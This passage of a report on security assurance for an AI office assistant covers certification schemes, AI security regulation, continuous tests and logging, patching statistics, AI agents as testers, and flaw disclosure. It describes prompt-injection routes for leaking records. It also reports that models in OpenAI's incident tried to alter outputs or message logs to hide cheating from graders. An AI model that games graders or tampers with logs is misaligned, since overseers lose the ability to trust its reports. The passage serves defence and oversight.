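| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether those controls also worked in practice | An independent accounting firm | A past period, often six to twelve months |

Common Criteria evaluations have seven assurance levels. At EAL1, evaluators mainly check that the product functions as its documents describe. EAL4 adds a methodical review of the design and some of the code, and EAL7 requires a design verified with formal proofs of the kind described earlier. A higher level means a deeper examination and a more capable simulated attacker, but it doesn't mean the product protects against more threats, because the developer's document defines the threats and the assumptions. A buyer who looks only at the level could install a product in conditions the evaluation didn't cover.

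A Common Criteria evaluation might suit the office assistant's mail gateway, which is small and changes rarely. It would suit the whole assistant poorly, because each new model would make it a new version. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would show that the firm has a process for identifying and treating risks, but the certified scope might be the data centre and exclude the assistant. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the auditor might confirm that a second person approved each sampled change to the list of approved destinations, which would support the assumption that the list is correct. But the report would cover a past period, not the next twelve months that the firm's claim covers. No scheme in the table would test whether a stranger's email can get a record out unless somebody had included that test in its scope.

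### Whether certified systems are safer

The evidence on this is thin, and much of it comes from people who promote the schemes. The UK government has cited 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a scheme that covers five basic technical measures. Basic measures such as prompt software updates surely help, but they may not explain all of the difference, because organisations choose whether to take part and careful ones are more likely to do so.

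A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose half of all firms are careful and have a 2% chance of a break-in each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones get a certificate that has no effect on that chance. The certified firms will have a break-in rate of 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%), and the others 8.4%, so the certificate would appear to more than halve the risk. A buyer choosing a supplier could still use it as a sign of a careful firm, but buying it would not make a firm safer.

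Some direct examinations of certified systems have found security flaws that certification missed. In 2014 Tom Van Goethem and colleagues studied security seals, which websites buy to show that a company has checked their security, and found that the sellers had certified obviously insecure sites. Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab announced in 2024 that a flaw in Infineon's security chips had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. An attacker needed expensive equipment and physical access to the device, so the evaluations may still have prevented easier attacks. These findings match the experience of the late 1990s, when evaluated products fared no better than others.

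Certification probably helps most when it forces a firm to do something specific that it had put off. Shukla and colleagues distinguish audits, in which experts judge the controls and the system's design, from compliance checks, which confirm that the system meets a standard. A customer can ask for both, and should ask to read the auditor's exceptions before the certificate.

### Requirements for AI systems

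General schemes don't require anyone to consider prompt injection, so standards bodies and legislators have been writing rules specifically for AI.

| Instrument | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems, in 13 principles from design to disposal | European Standard, announced in January 2026; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
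| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI | Preliminary draft published in December 2025; voluntary |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Selections from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, including sets for single agents and for groups of agents | NIST set out the plan in August 2025; voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
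| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including cybersecurity | In application since 2 August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |

The baseline from ETSI, a European standards organisation, is the most immediately useful of these for a small firm. One provision requires least privilege, meaning that an AI system receives only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. It also requires somebody to assess the risk of granting those permissions. The office assistant's firm could use its threat model and settings as evidence that it meets this provision. The NIST overlays should eventually be more specific about agents, because they start from controls that many organisations already have.

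Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions attacks on training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The dates in the table reflect an amendment that took effect in July 2026, which The National Law Review describes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act's high-risk categories include systems used for hiring or judging creditworthiness. An ordinary office assistant probably falls outside them, but could fall within them if the firm began using it to rank job applicants.

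Article 55 requires the supplier of the underlying model, if that model is capable enough, to test it adversarially, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't cover how a customer connects the model to a database. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of a supplier's response. It covers models that fall under the EU Act or California's frontier AI law, mostly after release, and in some cases models used internally that might get around human oversight. A customer can cite such a document as evidence about the supplier, but not about its own assistant.

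Laws can also make audits compulsory, as Illinois's AI audit law does. This removes one source of selection bias, because careless developers can't decline the audit. Its value still depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what is made public. The terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI can be criticized on the same points.

### Questions for any assurance document

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* recommends judging how well a document is written separately from how strong its evidence is, because readers may be unable to get at the evidence behind a well-organised document. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) adds the rule that a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Under that rule, a formal proof about the office assistant's gateway can't make up for an untested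 list of routes.

A reader can apply both ideas by asking a few questions, several of which are based on Dykstra's conditions for relying on a system that nobody fully understands.

- **What exactly is the claim?** It should name the system, the property, the attacker, the conditions and the period. "Our assistant is enterprise-grade" names none of them.
- **Which version did the assessors examine, and is it the one in use?** If the firm changed the model in October, a test from June is about a different assistant.
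- **What did they leave out, and who decided that?** A certificate whose scope excludes the package proxy says nothing about leaks through it.
- **Can I see the evidence, or only a summary?** An AI agent's fluent explanation of why its own work is secure doesn't count as evidence.
- **Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?** A clean result from testers who could only send email deserves little weight if the likeliest leak is through a name lookup.
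- **Could the system under test have altered the evidence?** Singh and colleagues include attacks on the test environment and its records in their threat model. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit the logs that the auditor reads.
- **Who looked for reasons why the claim might be wrong?** The document should list the defeaters they found and what happened to each. An empty list suggests that nobody looked.
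- **What risk remains, and who accepted it?** The answer should be a named person with the authority to switch the assistant off.
- **What would make this document invalid, and how quickly would anyone notice?** If the firm approves a new file-sharing site on Monday, somebody should know by Tuesday that the argument about outbound routes needs another look.

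## Keeping the claim true after release

The claim about the office assistant covers twelve months, but its tests and proofs describe the system only as it was when it was examined. After its 2026 incident, OpenAI warned that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and often acquire gaps by accident. The firm making the claim about the assistant therefore has to keep checking the conditions behind it for the full twelve months.

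### How a true claim lapses

Changes that each look harmless can together open a gap. Suppose that in March someone approves a file-sharing site for the marketing department. In May, someone else, who may never have spoken to the first person, lets the half of the assistant that handles customer records upload files to approved sites. Neither change alone would leak a record, but together they let a hijacked assistant upload records to a site where the attacker also has an account.

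A new tool or permission can add an attack route that nobody has tested. A model update can change how often prompt injections in emails succeed, and the supplier may update the model without changing its name.

The claim can also stop being true when the firm changes nothing. Researchers may publish a flaw in the proxy's software, which lets any attacker learn about it. Attackers also get better tools, and the capabilities that AISI measures have been doubling within months. Someone has to follow outside news to learn about these changes, because the firm's records only cover its own.

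### Conditions, tests and owners

The firm should start by listing the conditions that the claim depends on. Each condition needs an automatic test, a person responsible for it, an event that reopens the threat model, and a test result that suspends the assistant. The table shows these for three conditions, with invented details.

| Condition | Automatic test | Owner | Reopen the threat model when | Suspend access to records when |
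|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has only the tools and routes described | Every hour, compare its settings and outgoing connections with the approved design | Head of IT | Anyone proposes a new tool, permission or model version | Nobody can explain a connection within 30 minutes |
| The list of approved destinations is correct | Every night, match each entry to a change that two people approved, and check who owns the address | Customer data manager | Anyone proposes a destination that strangers can also use | An entry has no approval or a new owner |
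| The checks refuse every unapproved transfer | Every hour, try to send a marked false record to the firm's own unapproved server by each route | Head of security | A supplier publishes a flaw in the gateway or proxy | A marked record arrives |

The ownership check matters because a supplier may go out of business and let its domain name expire. An attacker who buys the domain will then receive any mail sent to it, even though the list hasn't changed. The hourly transfer test has to run from the assistant's own machine with the assistant's credentials, since traffic from another machine might pass through different controls.

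How often a test runs determines how long a fault can go unnoticed. With 73 injection attempts a year, one arrives about every five days. A weekly test would leave a fault open for three and a half days on average, and an average of 0.7 attempts would arrive in that time. An hourly test would leave it open for half an hour on average, so an attempt would arrive during about 1 fault in 240. An attacker who keeps probing would do better than these averages.

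Frequent tests also produce false alarms. Four routes tested every hour make 35,040 tests a year. If 1 in 10,000 wrongly reports a leak, the assistant will go offline three or four times a year. Repeating a failed test before suspending the assistant would prevent most of these interruptions but delay any suspension by a minute. The firm should also occasionally switch off a check on a copy of the system to confirm that the test detects the change.

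### Logs, reviews and suspension

At each trust boundary, the firm should log what the assistant requested, which email or web page it had read before the request, and whether the check allowed it. The entry need only identify the customer by number, because a copy of the customer's record could also be stolen from the log. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, recommends sending logs to a central store immediately, so that an intruder can't erase them on the machine they came from. It also recommends an alert if logs unexpectedly stop arriving.

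Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Mandiant reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, stayed for an average of 393 days, which is longer than the whole period the assistant's claim covers. If the firm discovered such an intruder after deleting the early logs, it couldn't determine whether any records had been taken, and might have to tell all its customers that theirs could have been. Keeping logs for 18 months would cover the claim's full period and allow some time for late discoveries.

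A review can cover only what has changed. Suppose the firm wants to add a calendar tool that exchanges data with the assistant's software and with outside correspondents. This adds one process and four data flows to the diagram, and so 18 STRIDE questions to the original 92. The team should answer the new questions before anyone turns the tool on. It should also review the whole model every few months, in case small changes have combined to create a new threat.

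The firm has to set the rules for suspension in advance, because whoever is on duty may let a useful system keep running, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. OpenAI has since promised to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, and is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. The office assistant could likewise lose access to customer records automatically when a test fails, and regain it only if the head of security restores it. Staff could still use the half that reads email and browses the web, so a suspension would disrupt less work and people would be less tempted to avoid it.

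### How fast attackers and defenders move

The firm needs to know how quickly to repair a published flaw, and the 2026 reports measure this for different groups. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability information, covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities between January and June. The evidence came from 79 sources, including VulnCheck's own decoy machines. A third of the flaws were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plugins, so the sample is less informative about office software.

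Mandiant's figures come from targeted attacks that it investigated in 2025. They leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, so true detection times are probably longer. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases between November 2024 and October 2025 from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others. SecurityWeek (2026) reports the patching figures from Verizon's report.

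Several of these measurements use the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records for flaws in the catalogue. Abbasi (2026) describes these records for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Previous year | Source |
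|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication | 23.4% (first half of 2026) | 28.9% | VulnCheck |
| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days | VulnCheck |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 43 days | 32 days | SecurityWeek, from Verizon |
| Flaws in CISA's catalogue that organisations patched fully | 26% | 38% | SecurityWeek, from Verizon |
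| Cases of CISA-listed flaws still open 28 days after listing | 35% | 27% | Abbasi |
| Median time before anyone detects an intruder | 14 days | 11 days | Mandiant |

VulnCheck's figure for attacks before a flaw was published is its closest measure of attacks before a patch existed, but the two can differ because developers sometimes release a patch before or after the flaw is publicly recorded. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) measures this more directly and estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average 7 days before the patch. In 2018, it began on average 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

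An average of −7 days and a median of 80 days can both be right. VulnCheck's sample includes old flaws that attackers had only just started to use, which raise the median; 11% of the sample had been public for more than four years. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull an average below zero.

The patching figures also may not be directly comparable. Abbasi reports a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it, compared with Verizon's 43, but he counts each affected machine separately, whereas Verizon's full patching presumably means that an organisation has repaired all of them. He concludes that manual repair can't keep up and that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells. Still, his records do show a growing workload, with cases linked to CISA's catalogue rising from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

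Most published flaws don't need this urgency. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added one flaw to its list of exploited flaws for roughly every 70 published. The number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while additions to the list rose only 10%, though attackers may exploit some of the new flaws later. This is a reason to repair the dangerous flaws first. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to do so and to defer lower-risk repairs. According to Tenable, a security company, agencies must patch the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether an attacker has already used them.

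The firm could adopt the three-day limit, but shouldn't rely on CISA's catalogue alone. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and only 12 of the 61 were in the catalogue. A listing is a good reason to act, but an unlisted flaw isn't necessarily safe to leave. The firm's own security tools should be among its highest priorities, because attackers exploited flaws in such tools faster than those in most other kinds of software. VulnCheck also found 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including software for building agents.

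### One exposure window

Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw in the office assistant's package proxy 7 days before the patch comes out (Kutscher's average), and the firm installs the patch 43 days after that (Verizon's median). The proxy is then exposed for 7 + 43 = 50 days. Patching within three days would reduce this to at most 10 days. The sum combines an average and a median from different samples, so it is only an illustration.

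VulnCheck's counts give a better estimate of the benefit of faster patching. Attackers were using 116 of the 495 flaws by the day of publication, and began using 75 more within 31 days and another 156 within a year. If the attacks were spread evenly within each period, a firm that patched on day 43 would be too late for about 40% of the flaws, and a firm that patched on day 3 for about 25%. Attacks probably cluster soon after publication, which would make the gain smaller. Even immediate patching would have been too late for the 23% under attack by the day of publication, so the firm still needs the other controls around the proxy.

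A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Suppose an intruder gets from the proxy to the customer database. The assistant normally reads 200 records a day and its limit is 300, so the intruder could take 100 a day without exceeding the limit. That adds up to 1,400 records over 14 days, Mandiant's median time before detection, and 12,200 over 122 days, the median in espionage cases. In 48% of Mandiant's cases, the organisation first heard of the intrusion from an outsider or the attacker. The firm should therefore search its logs whenever it patches a flaw that attackers were already using.

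### AI agents as permanent testers

OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break the conditions their security depends on. The hourly tests described above cover only routes that somebody has listed. An agent could look for routes that nobody thought of, and for combinations like the file-sharing site and the upload permission. A gap that opens on a random day stays open for six months on average if the firm tests only once a year. Attackers with their own agents would probably find it sooner.

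This is a good argument, but OpenAI made it before having much experience to report. In August 2026 the company was still developing the tools and carrying out its first assessments through its existing security teams.

A testing agent that runs permanently needs constant access, which an attacker could take over. In a case Mandiant investigated, a program called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to find and steal access tokens. A testing agent would be more useful to an attacker than that tool, because it would have credentials, attack software and a record of every weakness it had found. It could also follow instructions hidden in a web page or log entry it read during a test.

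Constant testing can hide real attacks too, because staff who see attacks from their own tester every day may learn to ignore them.

The tester's reports need checking as well. OpenAI found that the models in its incident sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used, which is a reason to keep a tester's logs where the tester can't reach them.

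In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from its commercial products made its models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. A firm that tests its systems with an AI agent should probably keep such safeguards in place, even if the agent then misses some flaws that a less restricted attacker would find.

Simple scripts can run the office assistant's hourly tests, because the tests need no judgement and the scripts can't look for other targets. After each significant change, an AI agent could spend four hours attacking a copy of the system that contains false records, using credentials that expire when the test ends. At $59 an hour, the price of the more successful agent in the university trial, 50 such tests a year would cost $11,800. Running the agent continuously would cost about $517,000 a year, excluding pay for anyone supervising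 it. The copy will differ from the live system, so the firm still needs to test the live one occasionally, under supervision.

### Reporting flaws to the people who can fix them

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software reports it privately to the developer, who gets an agreed time to fix it before the finder publishes the details. OpenAI did this on 6 July 2026, when it told the developer of its package service about a flaw that its agents had exploited. Publication lets users protect themselves and pressures slow developers, but it helps attackers if the fix isn't ready.

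AI has strained this arrangement by making flaws easier to find than to repair. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of some reporting programmes, including curl's, to the resulting backlog. VulnCheck counted more than 150 of Anthropic's findings that were still unpublished in mid-2026, after the company's own disclosure deadline had passed. Publishing them on time might have left users exposed, but the delay keeps users unaware of flaws that others may find. The office assistant's firm can at least publish an address for reports and make one person responsible for answering them.

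Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Under the legal test quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a flaw counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused it in a system without the owner's permission. The duty includes products that were already on the market.

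The time limits run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets them out:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or, for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification

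A single online platform sends each report to the relevant national response teams and ENISA. The reports aren't public, but the manufacturer must separately tell affected users. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Early accounts mostly concern the platform. It opened on the day the duty began, so manufacturers could not practise on the live system beforehand. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it was available only in English and that companies had to type each notification into a web form. A manufacturer that chooses the wrong national team may have to submit its report again, which is a serious nuisance under a 24-hour deadline. The platform did not yet accept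 voluntary reports, such as near misses.

It is too early to tell whether the duty will speed up repairs, but it has two foreseeable weaknesses. A manufacturer that doesn't look for attacks will rarely become aware of one, so the rule may burden careful companies most. The platform also collects details of unrepaired flaws, which makes it an attractive target. The Act partly allows for this by letting authorities delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances.

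The office assistant's firm probably has no duty under the Act, because it runs the assistant for its own staff and doesn't sell it. According to Mondaq, standalone cloud services also generally fall outside the Act, and data protection law and other rules may require separate reports of the same event. The firm may still benefit as a customer, because if its proxy supplier learns that attackers are exploiting the software, the firm may hear about it before a patch exists. It can then switch off the proxy and let the assistant use stored packages until the supplier fixes the flaw.
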